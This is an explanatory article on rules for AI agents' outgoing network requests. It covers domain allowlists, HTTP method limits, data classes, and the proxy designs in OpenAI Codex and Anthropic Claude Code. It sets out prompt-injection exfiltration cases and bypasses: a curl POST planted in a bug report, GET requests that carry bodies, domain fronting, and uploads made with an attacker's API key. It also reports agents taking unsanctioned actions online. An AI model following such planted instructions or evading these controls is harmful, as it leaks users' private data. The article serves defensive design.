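# Rules for AI agents' external network calls: domains, HTTP methods and data classes

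## What a rule on an agent's network requests has to decide

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running commands or sending web requests. Many agents need the web to look up documentation, install software, and read and write records in other companies' systems. The same connection can carry private data to someone who has no right to it, so operators set rules for the agent's network requests. They often enforce these rules with an egress proxy, a program outside the agent's sandbox (the closed environment in which the agent runs). All outgoing requests must pass through the proxy, which can refuse any of them.

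A customer-support agent at a small software company might read customer records, look up public documentation on the web and file tickets with an outside ticket service. It would also hold an API key, a secret string that proves to the ticket service that a request comes from the company. Each of these activities is legitimate, but some combinations would be a data breach.

### How an agent comes to send a request

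A host program, not the model, makes an agent's network requests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the host program gives the model a list of tools and the model outputs a structured call, a piece of text that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The host program executes the call and adds the result to the model's input for its next step. A tool can be as narrow as "create a ticket" or as broad as a command line, from which the agent can send any request it can write.

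Suppose a customer complains that file exports fail. The support agent might call a database tool for the customer's record, then a fetch tool for the manual page on exports, then a ticket tool with a title and a description of the fault. The last two calls send web requests to outside servers. The model, not an employee, wrote the address and text of both requests, and what it wrote depends on everything it had read up to then, including text from strangers.

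Surapani and colleagues point out that the user who asked for the task, the model that chose the action, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate parties. The ticket service can therefore tell from a valid API key which company is calling, but not whether anyone there wanted this particular call. Their review argues for authorising each tool call, reads as well as writes, when it happens instead of granting broad trust at the start of a session.

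### The parts of an HTTPS request

HTTP is the protocol of the web, and HTTPS is HTTP inside TLS, which encrypts it in transit. When the support agent files a ticket, its request has seven parts that a rule might check. The host is the name of the server, and the port is the number of a service on that server, 443 by default for HTTPS. The path and the query string (whatever follows a question mark in the address) identify a resource on the server. The method is the action the client asks the server to perform. Headers are short named fields with information about the request, and the API key usually travels in one of them. The body holds the main content, here the text of the ticket.

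*HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke), the current internet standard, defines eight methods. GET retrieves a copy of a resource. POST submits data for the server to process in its own way, for instance by creating a record. PUT replaces a resource with the enclosed data, and DELETE removes one. The standard classes GET and three lesser-used methods (HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE) as "safe", meaning that they are essentially read-only and the client does not request or expect any change on the server.

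A "safe" request can still expose an agent's private data, because the definition concerns the state of the server, not confidentiality. Most servers log every request, whatever its method, and Fielding and colleagues warn that a GET request built from a form can put sensitive data into the address. They also recommend that software support addresses of at least 8,000 bytes, enough for a few pages of plain text.

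The method is an imperfect guide to changes on the server too. The standard gives the example of editing software in which an address ending in "page?do=delete" triggers a deletion, even on a GET. The standard requires the site's owner to block this, but a proxy cannot check whether the owner did. Conversely, many services use POST for searches that change nothing. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) added the QUERY method for such searches. QUERY is safe, like GET, but carries a body, like POST, so an operator who allows "all safe methods" would now allow requests with a full body.

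How much of a request a proxy can read depends on encryption. An agent whose software is configured to use the proxy begins an HTTPS exchange with a CONNECT request, which names only a host and a port. If the proxy allows the connection, it opens a tunnel and forwards encrypted bytes in both directions without being able to read them. With TLS interception, the proxy instead decrypts the request, checks it and encrypts it again for the server. This works only if the agent's machine trusts the certificate that the proxy presents in place of the server's.

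| Part of the request | In the ticket example | Readable without decryption | Readable with TLS interception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | `tickets.example` | Yes | Yes |
| Port | `443` | Yes | Yes |
| Method | `POST` | No | Yes |
| Path | `/v2/tickets` | No | Yes |
| Query string | `notify=billing` | No | Yes |
| Headers | API key, content type | No | Yes |
| Body | Title and description of the fault | No | Yes |

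Fielding and colleagues recommend that proxies limit CONNECT to known ports or to a list of safe targets. The second option amounts to a domain allowlist, which lets an agent contact only the domains listed. Without decrypting traffic, a proxy can enforce little more than this. A rule on methods, paths or data requires either intercepting and decrypting the traffic or checking the request in the host program before encryption.

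Even the host name is less certain when the client does not know about the proxy. Such a "transparent" proxy intercepts traffic addressed directly to the server and takes the name from the Server Name Indication (SNI), a field that the client normally sends unencrypted when it opens a TLS connection. *Encrypted Client Hello Deployment Considerations* (Campling, Vixie and colleagues, 2026), an internet working draft, reports that proxies treat this field as provisional and check it against other evidence, since it can differ from the real destination, particularly in traffic between machines. Clients may also encrypt the field, using a method specified in *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues). An observer can then tell which provider a client is contacting but not which of the sites behind that provider. Campling and colleagues list explicit proxies, the kind that receive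 a CONNECT request, among the remedies. These are fairly easy to adopt for an agent in a sandbox, since the operator controls the software on both sides.

### Prompt injection and exfiltration

Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) credits the first demonstration to Perez and Ribeiro, who showed that a line such as "ignore the previous prompt" could displace an application's own instructions. Greshake and colleagues then extended the attack to the indirect case, in which the attacker hides the instruction in a page or document that the model will retrieve during ordinary work, and never talks to the model directly. The results include unauthorised calls to outside services and exfiltration, which means sending data to a party not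 entitled to it.

An indirect attack on the support agent could be as simple as an edit to a community-maintained documentation page. The attacker adds an instruction for support assistants to "verify the account" by fetching a URL that ends with the customer's name and email. The agent has already read the customer's record, so the model has both values. If the model follows the instruction, the host program sends an ordinary GET request, and the attacker reads the values from a server log without breaking into a system or stealing a password.

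Surapani and colleagues class this as a form of the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. They argue that training models to resist injection is not enough and that explicit controls on actions are also needed. That seems right, particularly for data leaks, where an attacker can try many wordings and needs only one to succeed.

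The support agent is exposed because it reads text from outsiders, holds private data and can send requests, all in the same session. An attacker needs the outside text to carry an instruction, private data worth sending and the network to send it over. The company can't remove any of these entirely, because the agent's job is to read customers' messages, use their records to answer them and send tickets over the web. But the company can narrow the set of requests that get through.

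Agents can misuse network access even when no attacker is involved. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), agents had live internet access, and some took unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts and services. OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had no explicit instructions on how they could use that access.

### Why "network allowed" is too coarse

The simplest control is a single switch for network access. Leaving it on lets the agent fetch a manual page, but also lets it upload a customer file to a stranger's server. Turning it off blocks both, and also stops the agent from filing tickets. The company wants to allow some of these requests and block others, which a single switch can't do, so it will probably leave the switch on.

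Checking requests afterwards is a poor substitute for refusing them beforehand. Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2026) observe in *Data Classification Practices*, a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that organisations lose control of shared data once it leaves their boundary. A log can show that a customer's record went to the wrong server, but it cannot bring the record back. Some products already offer finer settings for domains and methods, which help but don't address what data a permitted request contains.

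### Classes of data

A policy cannot list every customer record separately, so it uses data classes, which are categories of data that it treats alike. *Data Classification Concepts and Considerations for Improving Data Protection* (Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues, 2023) defines data classification as the process an organisation uses to characterise its data with persistent labels so it can manage the data properly. The organisation first writes down its types of data and the rules for recognising them. It then finds the data, analyses it and attaches the labels. Each label carries protection requirements, such as encryption or a limit on who may have access.

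Four-level data classification schemes are common. The *Data Classification Standard* (2023) from WaTech, Washington State's technology agency, requires the state's other agencies to use its four categories or be able to translate their own into them. The table lists those categories beside shorter class names that a company might use.

| WaTech category | Meaning | Company's class | In the support agent's work |
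|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Open to release; needs no protection from disclosure | Public | A manual page |
| Sensitive | No specific legal protection, but for official use only | Internal | Staff notes on a known fault |
| Confidential | Specifically protected by law from release | Customer data | A customer's name and email |
| Confidential, special handling | Protected by law, with especially strict handling rules and serious consequences from disclosure | Secret | The API key |

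The last row is only an approximate match. WaTech designed its top category for information that the law protects, but a company would put an API key there because anyone who holds the key can act as the company.

Four levels can also be too few. In an example from Newhouse and colleagues, a company might rate a customer's name and birthdate as "Privacy High" and the customer's number of support tickets as "Privacy Medium". The support agent handles both. If the outside ticket service may receive the ticket count but not the birthdate, a single "customer data" class cannot express the rule.

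Most real requests mix classes. A ticket may combine staff notes on a fault with the email address of the customer who reported it. WWU's *Data Classification Guidelines*, from Western Washington University, give such mixtures the highest classification of any part. If the classes have ranks from 1 (public) to 4 (secret), then

class(request) = max(class(part 1), class(part 2), …, class(part n)).

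This is better read as a minimum. WaTech warns that a piece of data is generally more sensitive when combined with other data, such as an account number next to its owner's name. It asks agencies to review the classification of newly combined data, but an agent combines data all day and no one reviews each result.

Software can do some of the labelling. For the 2026 guide, Newhouse and colleagues had commercial tools scan 25,884 files of synthetic patient data for items such as names, birthdates and billing numbers. One tool gave its highest privacy label to 12,431 of the files. The project was not designed to check the labels for errors, so this figure does not measure accuracy. The task was also easier than a proxy's, because the files were stored in a known folder and the team had configured the tools to find the items the files contained. A proxy has to label a request body that the agent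 has only just generated. The model may have summarised, translated or reworded the customer's record, and the new text comes with no label.

There are broadly two ways to determine the class of data in a request. The system can inspect the request's bytes (content inspection), or it can attach a provenance label to data when the agent reads it and carry that label over to anything derived from the data.

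### The decision as a function

With these pieces, the question a policy has to answer for each outgoing request is the value of

allow(host, path, method, data class),

which is either yes or no. The port can go with the host. The query string, the headers and the body have no argument of their own, since they matter here mainly for the data they contain, and they enter through the data class. (Where a query string selects an action, as in the deletion example, a careful policy would treat it as part of the path.)

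Default deny is the rule that a request is refused unless some rule allows it. Let each rule *r* list a set of hosts H(*r*), paths P(*r*), methods M(*r*) and data classes C(*r*). Then

allow(*h*, *p*, *m*, *c*) = yes if some rule *r* has *h* in H(*r*), *p* in P(*r*), *m* in M(*r*) and *c* in C(*r*); otherwise no.

With no rules, the agent can't send any requests. A "network allowed" rule permits every request. A domain allowlist checks only the host and ignores the rest of the request, including the HTTP method and the data being sent.

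Each of the four arguments can change the answer by itself. The support agent may GET a page from the documentation site, but the same GET to an unknown host might be the injected "verification" request. It may POST to the path that creates tickets but should not POST to a path on the same service that changes settings, where one request could have copies of all future tickets forwarded to an outsider. It may GET an existing ticket but has no reason to DELETE it. It may file a ticket that describes a fault but should not file one that includes the customer's birthdate, even if the host, path and method are the same.

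The API key belongs to the highest class, but every request to the ticket service must include it, while a birthdate, which belongs to a lower class, must not go there. A rule such as "this host may receive anything up to class 3" can't express this, so C(*r*) is a set of classes rather than a maximum class. Under the maximum rule, the key in the header also makes every ticket request count as secret, whatever is in the body. One way to avoid this is to permit this key in this header to this host, then classify the rest of the request without it.

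Default deny can stall a task, because the documentation the agent needs may be on a site that nobody thought to list, and the agent then has to wait until someone changes the policy. Allowing everything except known bad destinations avoids that problem but can hardly stop exfiltration, because an attacker can register a new domain in minutes. AISI chose denial for its own tests, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). It will now require an active justification for internet access, which it previously granted as standard in its cyber testing, and it is adding fine-grained network controls to the simulated networks it uses.

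The harder choice is how to treat a request whose data class nobody can determine, such as an upload in a format the proxy cannot open. Under default deny, the request fails because no rule lists an unknown class. This will block some legitimate work, and operators will be tempted to treat unknown data as public. If they do, the data-class check will stop only data that is easy to recognise, and an attacker who can instruct the model can have it encode the data first.

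## OpenAI Codex: a domain list and a limit on request methods

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lets users restrict requests by host and HTTP method. The cloud version works on a copy of the user's code in a container on OpenAI's computers. The local version runs on the user's machine and has its own network proxy. OpenAI changed that proxy twice in its first five weeks to enforce a method rule on encrypted traffic.

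### Network access in the cloud version

According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, the company starts a cloud task by preparing a container with the user's repository (a project's files and their history) and then configures the agent's internet access, which is off unless the user changes it. Setup scripts, which install the software the project depends on, always have full internet access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* adds that any secrets the user has configured, such as API keys, are available during setup, and that OpenAI removes them before the agent starts.

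With this order, much of the work that needs a network is done before the model has read anything. Removing the secrets after setup is also the only part of the design that depends on a class of data, since an agent can't send a key that is no longer in its container. This doesn't protect a key that a setup script has copied into a file, or the user's code, which has to stay because the agent works on it. Setup carries some risk, because a malicious package could run code during installation, when both the secrets and the open network are available. But the user chooses the setup commands in advance, so a web page that the agent reads later can't change them.

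A user who turns access on for the agent chooses a starting list of domains. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes three:

- "None" is an empty list, to which the user adds domains.
- "Common dependencies" is a ready-made list of sites that programmers download software from, and the user can add to it.
- "All (unrestricted)" permits every domain.

A separate option permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests and blocks all others, including POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE. A HEAD request returns the headers that a GET would return, without the content, and an OPTIONS request returns information about what a server supports.

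OpenAI introduced these controls on 3 June 2025. The software developer Simon Willison reproduced the settings screen that day, and it had the on-off switch, the domain list and the choice of methods. The same controls appear in OpenAI's *智能体互联网访问*, a Chinese edition of the documentation from September 2026.

If H is the chosen set of domains and M is the chosen set of methods, the cloud policy is

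allow(*h*, *p*, *m*, *c*) = yes if *h* is in H and *m* is in M; otherwise no.

The path *p* and the data class *c* don't affect the answer. Each environment also has only one H and one M, so a user can't permit POST to one site and only GET to the others.

### What is on the common list

The common list had 71 domains in May 2026, and the September edition has the same 71. Willison (2025), in *Codex agent internet access*, also counted 71 at launch, although OpenAI promises to update the list as users give feedback and development tools change. The table groups some of the domains by purpose.

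| Kind of site | Examples from the list |
|---|---|
| Code hosting | `github.com`, `gitlab.com`, `bitbucket.org`, `sourceforge.net` |
| Package registries | `npmjs.org`, `pypi.org`, `crates.io`, `rubygems.org`, `nuget.org` |
| Container images | `docker.io`, `ghcr.io`, `quay.io`, `gcr.io` |
| Operating systems | `debian.org`, `ubuntu.com`, `alpinelinux.org`, `archlinux.org` |
| Languages and build tools | `golang.org`, `nodejs.org`, `swift.org`, `gradle.org` |
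| Large companies' main domains | `google.com`, `microsoft.com`, `azure.com`, `oracle.com` |

OpenAI's cloud documentation doesn't specify whether a domain on the list also covers its subdomains. Each entry probably does, because `githubusercontent.com` and `pythonhosted.org` are on the list and both serve their files from subdomains. If so, `google.com` and `azure.com` allow far more than software downloads.

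Willison thought the approach sensible but warned that any of the 71 domains might let an attacker extract data. Several are shared services, where an attacker can open an account as easily as the user can. For that reason, Willison also endorsed OpenAI's advice to restrict HTTP methods.

### A planted instruction in a bug report

OpenAI illustrates the danger with an example in which a user asks Codex to fix a bug reported on GitHub. In the report, the attacker claims that a short script causes an error and asks the reader to run it and provide the output. The script uses `git show HEAD` to print the most recent commit (a saved change to the code) and passes it to `curl`, a program that sends web requests. `curl` then sends the commit as the body of a POST request to `httpbin.org`, a public site for testing web requests, which stands in for the attacker's server.

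OpenAI says the attack leaks the last commit message. It would usually leak more, because `git show HEAD` also prints the lines of code that changed. The instruction is hard to recognise as an attack because running a script from a bug report is a normal way to investigate a bug. OpenAI's May 2026 documentation stated that Codex would run the script. The September edition warns only that data may leak if the agent follows the instructions.

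The request fails if access is off, and otherwise the result depends on both settings. The table compares OpenAI's example with two variations an attacker might try, assuming the user has added no domains to the common list.

| Domains | Methods | POST to `httpbin.org` | GET to `httpbin.org` | POST to a listed site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common dependencies | All | Fails | Fails | Gets through |
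| Common dependencies | GET, HEAD, OPTIONS | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| All | GET, HEAD, OPTIONS | Fails | Gets through | Fails |
| All | All | Gets through | Gets through | Gets through |

Either setting alone stops the request in OpenAI's example. The common list blocks it because `httpbin.org` isn't on the list, and the method limit blocks it because the script uses POST.

The method limit is the easier of the two to evade if the attacker can choose the destination. The attacker can replace POST with GET in the script, and `curl` will send a GET request with the same body. Fielding and colleagues advise clients not to do this unless the server has indicated support for it, because a body in a GET request has no defined meaning and some servers reject the request. An attacker's own server can accept it. OPTIONS requests may carry a body too, and an attacker can also put data in the URL of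 a GET request. OpenAI's description of the cloud setting mentions no check on bodies, so users can't assume that a request with a permitted method has no body.

A domain list with no method limit has a different weakness, because the agent can post data on a listed site where the attacker can read it. Using both controls is stronger than using either alone. An attacker usually can't read GitHub's server logs, so a GET to `github.com` containing private data would normally deliver the data only to GitHub. The agent would need a POST to leave the data in a public comment. This argument fails for a listed domain that shows its customers records of incoming requests or lets them run their own servers.

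### What a "safe" method promises

The HTTP standard classes GET, HEAD and OPTIONS as "safe", meaning that the client requests only to read. The server may still make changes, and Fielding and colleagues hold that the client is not accountable for effects it did not request. Their example is a click on a web advertisement, a safe request that often causes a charge to the advertiser's account.

Some site owners do not meet the standard's requirement to block deletions and similar actions on safe requests such as GET. Many unsubscribe links, for instance, take effect on a plain GET. An agent limited to GET can therefore still make changes on badly designed sites, or on sites an attacker built for the purpose.

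Even so, the distinction suits Codex's purpose fairly well. It was mainly meant to let search engines' crawlers follow links, and browsers load pages in advance, without risk of harm. But the standard also covers software that restricts its own automatic use of unsafe methods when it processes untrusted content. A coding agent reading a stranger's bug report fits that description, although Fielding and colleagues published the standard in June 2022, before such agents were common. On a site that follows the standard, the limit should stop an agent from opening an account, publishing a package or deleting a record, whether an attacker has misled the agent or it has gone wrong by itself.

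Codex's option allows only three of the safe HTTP methods. It leaves out TRACE, a testing tool that asks the server to return the request as received. The standard forbids clients from putting sensitive data, such as stored credentials, in a TRACE request because the response might disclose it. The option also leaves out QUERY, which Reschke and colleagues defined in June 2026 as a safe method with a request body. InfoQ's *IETF Publishes RFC 10008, Adding the QUERY Method for Safe Requests* (2026) describes QUERY as the first new standard method since PATCH in 2010. Because OpenAI named three methods instead of allowing all safe ones, the rule did not loosen when QUERY was added.

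### Reading that needs POST

The method limit also blocks some requests that only read data, such as cloning a repository, which means copying it from a server with Git. Most projects use Git to record changes to their code. Git's protocol documentation describes the HTTPS requests for cloning and for pushing, which means sending new commits to the server.

| | Clone or fetch | Push |
|---|---|---|
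| First request | GET `/info/refs?service=git-upload-pack` | GET `/info/refs?service=git-receive-pack` |
| Second request | POST `/git-upload-pack` | POST `/git-receive-pack` |
| Body of the second request | Identifiers of the commits the client wants and those it already has | The branches to change, and the new commits themselves |
| Effect on the repository | None | Changes it |

(The paths follow the repository's own address. The names take the server's point of view, so "upload" is what the server does when a client downloads.)

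Under Codex's limit, the first request of a clone succeeds, so the agent can list the repository's branches and versions. The second request fails, so the agent can't download the files. The limit treats the push the same way, though the clone only reads and the push could publish the user's private code.

Git's documentation describes an older "dumb" protocol that reads a repository's files using only GET requests, provided the server makes those files available. Some code-hosting sites also let an agent download a snapshot of a project as a single file with GET. QUERY would suit this kind of reading, but Git's protocol predates it by many years, and Codex's limit would block it anyway.

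Many cloud tasks avoid this problem because OpenAI copies the main repository into the container before the agent starts, and setup scripts can clone others. The problem arises when the agent discovers mid-task that it needs another repository, perhaps for a library that the project takes directly from GitHub. The user then has to either add a clone to the setup script and start again, or permit all methods. That permission applies to every domain on the list, so a user who only wants to clone from GitHub also allows the agent to send POST requests to all the other sites.

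A rule that included the path could separate the two operations by allowing POST to addresses ending in `/git-upload-pack` and refusing it for those ending in `/git-receive-pack`. The cloud settings don't support such a rule, but the local version's proxy has something close to it.

### Domain rules in the local version

The local version of Codex also starts with network access off. Turning it on is a bigger step than in the cloud because, according to OpenAI, commands then have unrestricted access unless the user also enables a feature called `network_proxy`. With the proxy enabled, an empty domain list blocks every outside host.

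In Codex's local domain list, the entry `example.com` matches only that host, `*.example.com` matches its subdomains but not `example.com` itself, and `**.example.com` matches both. A deny rule always overrides an allow rule.

The owner of a domain decides which network address it points to, so a permitted domain can still direct the agent to a company's internal servers. To guard against this, Codex looks up the address before connecting and, by default, blocks it if it belongs to a private network. OpenAI warns that this reduces the risk without eliminating it, because the address can change between the check and the connection. It recommends that users who face that threat also use a firewall.

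Approvals can weaken the domain list too. The program that runs the proxy can allow an unlisted host based on the command that made the request, and OpenAI's sample code allows any request from a command that starts with `curl`. Under such a rule, a user who approved `curl` once would let it reach every public host that no deny rule covers.

### Enforcing a method rule on encrypted traffic

The local proxy has two modes. Full mode, the default, permits all methods, and "limited" mode, which OpenAI intends for read-only access, permits GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. (Codex also has a permission profile named `:read-only`, but according to OpenAI's *Permissions* that profile keeps the commands Codex runs on the user's machine read-only. It is separate from the limit on HTTP methods.)

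In the first version of the proxy, from 23 January 2026, limited mode had little effect. According to the instructions in OpenAI's *codex-network-proxy* (2026), the limit applied only to unencrypted HTTP. HTTPS requests went through an encrypted tunnel, so the proxy could not read their method. An agent in this supposedly read-only mode could therefore send a POST request to any permitted HTTPS site, and most sites now use HTTPS.

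Four days later OpenAI (2026) closed the gap by refusing all HTTPS tunnels in limited mode. This enforced the limit but also blocked harmless GET requests to HTTPS sites. On 24 February OpenAI (2026) changed the proxy to permit HTTPS in limited mode if TLS interception is on and refuse it otherwise.

| Limited mode | GET to a permitted HTTPS site | POST to a permitted HTTPS site |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January | Gets through | Gets through |
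| 27 January | Fails | Fails |
| 24 February, interception off | Fails | Fails |
| 24 February, interception on | Gets through | Fails |

Only interception makes a read-only mode work as a user would expect. A comment in the proxy's code, reproduced in Docs.rs' *zerobox-network-proxy 0.3.0*, gives this as the feature's purpose.

To intercept a request, the proxy has to impersonate the destination server. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Network Proxy*, it does this by creating a certificate for the requested site, signed by a private certificate authority that Codex keeps on the user's machine.

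Programs that accept only their own built-in list of certificates will refuse the connection. The proxy can also read everything it decrypts, including passwords. Anyone who stole the certificate authority's key could impersonate any website to software that trusts that authority.

One of Vaughan's sample configurations shows how easily a user can overlook the dependence on interception. This strict profile for an automated build turns on limited mode and allows a single package registry, but it doesn't mention interception. If interception is off, the proxy will refuse every HTTPS request to that registry. The profile also denies `*`, meaning all hosts. OpenAI's documentation permits `*` only in allow rules, and even if the deny rule were accepted, it would override the permission for the registry.

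A method rule also works only on web traffic that passes through the proxy. Codex's local proxy accepts connections over SOCKS5, a protocol that relays data for many kinds of program. Limited mode blocks SOCKS5 because the protocol has no HTTP methods of its own. WebSocket connections, which some sites use for live updates, usually begin with a GET request and then carry messages in both directions. A proxy that checks only the opening request would therefore let the agent send anything afterwards.

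The cloud version seems to block traffic that avoids its proxy. In *Codex internet access not working*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that test programs could not reach an outside service even with internet access turned on. Another user replied that the programs had to be configured to use the proxy. OpenAI's page on cloud access doesn't explain how the method limit works for HTTPS. The proxy presumably decrypts requests, since otherwise it would have to block all HTTPS traffic or let it through without checking the method.

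Once the local proxy, OpenAI's *codex-network-proxy*, can read requests, it can apply finer rules. By April 2026 these included rules for individual HTTPS hosts that match on the method, path, query string and headers. If a host has such rules, the proxy refuses any request to it that matches none of them, even in full mode. A user could permit cloning from one GitHub repository with a rule for GET on its `/info/refs` path and another for POST on its `/git-upload-pack` path. A push would fail because no rule would match a POST to `/git-receive-pack`. The user would need separate rules for each repository, because path rules match the beginning of a path and Git puts the name of the operation at the end.

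These rules can also remove the header that carries a login token and insert a token from the user's own settings. The model then never needs to handle the token, and the proxy discards any token that a planted instruction supplied. The rules can't yet examine the body of a request, so a POST that matches a rule goes through with whatever data it contains. OpenAI has reserved a setting for examining the body in a future release.

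## Claude Code: what an allowed domain does and does not identify

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a network sandbox with simpler rules than Codex's. Each rule specifies a host and sometimes a port, and the sandbox has no built-in limit on HTTP methods. The design therefore relies heavily on the assumption behind any domain allowlist that the domain determines who receives the data. In October 2025 a researcher showed that this assumption was false for one of Anthropic's own domains.

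### A proxy outside the sandbox

The sandbox, which is off by default, covers the shell commands that Claude runs and any programs those commands start. According to Anthropic, a sandboxed command has no direct route to the network. On Linux it runs in a separate network environment with no outside connection, and macOS by default blocks every connection except the one to a proxy. The proxy runs on the user's machine, outside the sandbox, and compares the host name of each connection with lists of allowed and denied domains. Programs that can't use a proxy, such as most database drivers, can't connect even to an allowed host.

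The list of allowed domains starts empty. When a command needs a host that isn't on the list, it waits while Claude Code asks the user, who can allow the host for the session or permanently. In "auto mode", Claude names the hosts that a command needs, and a second model reviews them together with the command. If the request is approved, only that command can reach those hosts, and only while it runs. A strict setting blocks every unlisted host with no prompt or review.

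The result is a plain domain allowlist, and an entry without a port covers every port on the host.

Even a rule this crude can stop attacks that the model does not. In an exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that included, among routine steps, sending the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published that May. The instruction came from the user, so a filter for planted text had nothing to detect. A domain list would have blocked the request, since the work did not need that address. By default, sandboxed commands can read almost the whole computer, including credential files, so the domain list has a lot to protect.

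Asking the user is a weaker control than it seems. Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission prompts, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as they saw more prompts. The sandbox was partly a response to this. *Beyond permission prompts*, Anthropic's announcement of the sandbox, reported 84% fewer prompts in internal use. Users may read each prompt more carefully when there are fewer of them, but neither figure measures whether they judged the domains correctly.

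Some requests don't pass through the sandbox's proxy. Claude's built-in tool for fetching web pages runs outside the sandbox and follows separate permission rules. A saved rule that lets this tool read a site also adds the site to the sandbox's list of allowed domains, so a user who lets Claude read documentation also lets shell commands POST to the same host. Claude may also ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. If the user has already approved all commands that start with `curl`, a failed `curl` command can be rerun this way without a prompt. Users can turn these reruns off.

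### What the proxy does not see

Anthropic documents several limits of the host check. The proxy does not decrypt traffic by default, so it can't inspect what a command sends. It also relies on the host name supplied by the connecting program, which may be malicious. Such a program can use domain fronting, where it names one site in the unencrypted part of the connection and requests another site on the same provider in the encrypted part. Anthropic also warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can allow data exfiltration.

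An experimental setting makes the proxy decrypt traffic to insert credentials, but it does not add content filtering. Users who want that have to run their own proxy. Claude Code's domain lists and prompts do not apply to traffic sent to that proxy, so it has to restrict domains as well as filter content.

Domain fronting and broad domains need different remedies. Fronting sends data to a host that the user never allowed, and a proxy that decrypts the request can catch the mismatch between the two names. With a broad domain such as GitHub's, the data goes to a host that the user did allow, so decryption helps only if the policy also has a rule about which GitHub accounts may receive it.

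### An upload to Anthropic's own domain

Claude's chat product can run code in a container on Anthropic's servers. In October 2025, its default network setting allowed only a short list of domains, mainly for downloading software. The first entry was `api.anthropic.com`, which programs use to access Anthropic's services. The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* that an attacker could use this entry to steal a user's data.

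One of the services at that address stores files for customers, and the API key in an upload determines whose account the file goes to. Rehberger showed that a document with planted instructions could lead Claude to use the attacker's key instead of the user's when uploading one of the user's past conversations, so that the file appeared in the attacker's account. The service accepted files of up to 30 megabytes, and an attacker could have Claude upload several.

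Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, saying it concerned model safety. Rehberger replied that the problem was a security vulnerability in the default network setting. Five days after the report, Anthropic confirmed that such vulnerabilities were in scope and blamed the closure on a process error.

The classification determines what gets fixed. If the fault is in the model, the remedy is training, which does help, since Claude refused many of Rehberger's attempts. But on a prompt injection benchmark that Anthropic cites, attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. A rule in the network policy would block the upload on every attempt.

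The same gap reappeared in January 2026 in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, which runs code in a virtual machine (VM) on the user's computer. Two days after Cowork was released as a research preview, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described how hidden text in a document could make the agent upload a file of loan estimates, including partial Social Security numbers, to someone else's Anthropic account. The agent did not ask the user to approve any of this.

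Cowork can't work without `api.anthropic.com`, so Anthropic could hardly take that domain off the list. But allowing it had also allowed uploads to any Anthropic customer's account. In describing the Cowork flaw, Anthropic wrote that a listed domain is better understood as a "capability grant", though it had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations.

Other companies' agents have the same problem. Willison (2026) described an attack on Superhuman AI, an email assistant, in which an instruction planted in one message made it send the contents of dozens of other messages to an attacker's Google Form. The assistant's rules allowed it to load images from `docs.google.com`, but Google also hosts forms there, and anyone can create one. Superhuman treated the report as a priority and issued a fix.

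### Telling one account from another

Rehberger's case exposes a gap in the decision function as well as in a product. Compare a file that Claude uploads to its user's own account with the same file uploaded to an attacker's. The host, path, method and data class are identical in the two requests. No rule of the form allow(*h*, *p*, *m*, *c*) can permit one and refuse the other. The difference lies in the API key, which travels in a header and acts here as part of the address. The policy needs a further argument, *k*, for the credential:

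allow(*h*, *p*, *m*, *c*, *k*) = yes if some rule permits all five; otherwise no.

Rehberger had proposed a rule of this kind, in which the sandbox would let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic fixed Cowork in much the same way. A proxy in the VM decrypts traffic to Anthropic's domain and passes a request only if it carries the session token that Anthropic issued to that VM, so an upload with an attacker's key fails. Anthropic put the check in the VM because the attacker's key is valid and its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

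Malicious code in the VM can presumably tamper with a check inside the VM more easily than with one outside it. For Cowork sessions in the cloud, Anthropic sends all traffic through a proxy that the sandbox can't reconfigure, and the sandbox holds only short-lived credentials.

Hiding the user's own key from the agent is a separate protection and would not have stopped the upload. Claude Code can give commands a placeholder instead of a real key, and its proxy swaps in the real one on requests to chosen hosts. This prevents a command from leaking the user's key, but the command can still send the user's files with someone else's key, because the proxy lets other keys through.

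A credential rule has its own limits. The user's account on a code-hosting site can usually publish to the whole world, so an agent with the right key can still post private data in public. Anthropic advises operators who give an agent a powerful credential for an allowed domain to make sure the agent can't exfiltrate data through it. A public form may accept submissions with no credential at all. The useful rule depends on how each service decides who receives the data:

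| Allowed entry | Who can hold an account or resource there | What determines the recipient | A narrower rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `api.anthropic.com` | Any Anthropic customer | The API key | Accept only the session's own token |
| `github.com` | Anyone | The repository and its visibility | Limit pushes to one repository |
| `registry.npmjs.org` | Anyone who publishes packages | The package name | Allow downloads only |
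| `docs.google.com` | Anyone with a Google account | The document or form in the path | Limit the path |
| `*.amazonaws.com` | Any Amazon cloud customer | The subdomain | List the exact host |

The web version of Claude Code implements the GitHub rule. Its sandbox holds no GitHub token. Anthropic explains that the Git program in the sandbox uses a limited credential to send requests to a proxy. The proxy checks the credential, the branch and the repository, then attaches the real token and forwards the request. If a planted instruction tells Claude to push the code to an attacker's repository, the push should fail, even though the domain is the same as for a legitimate push.

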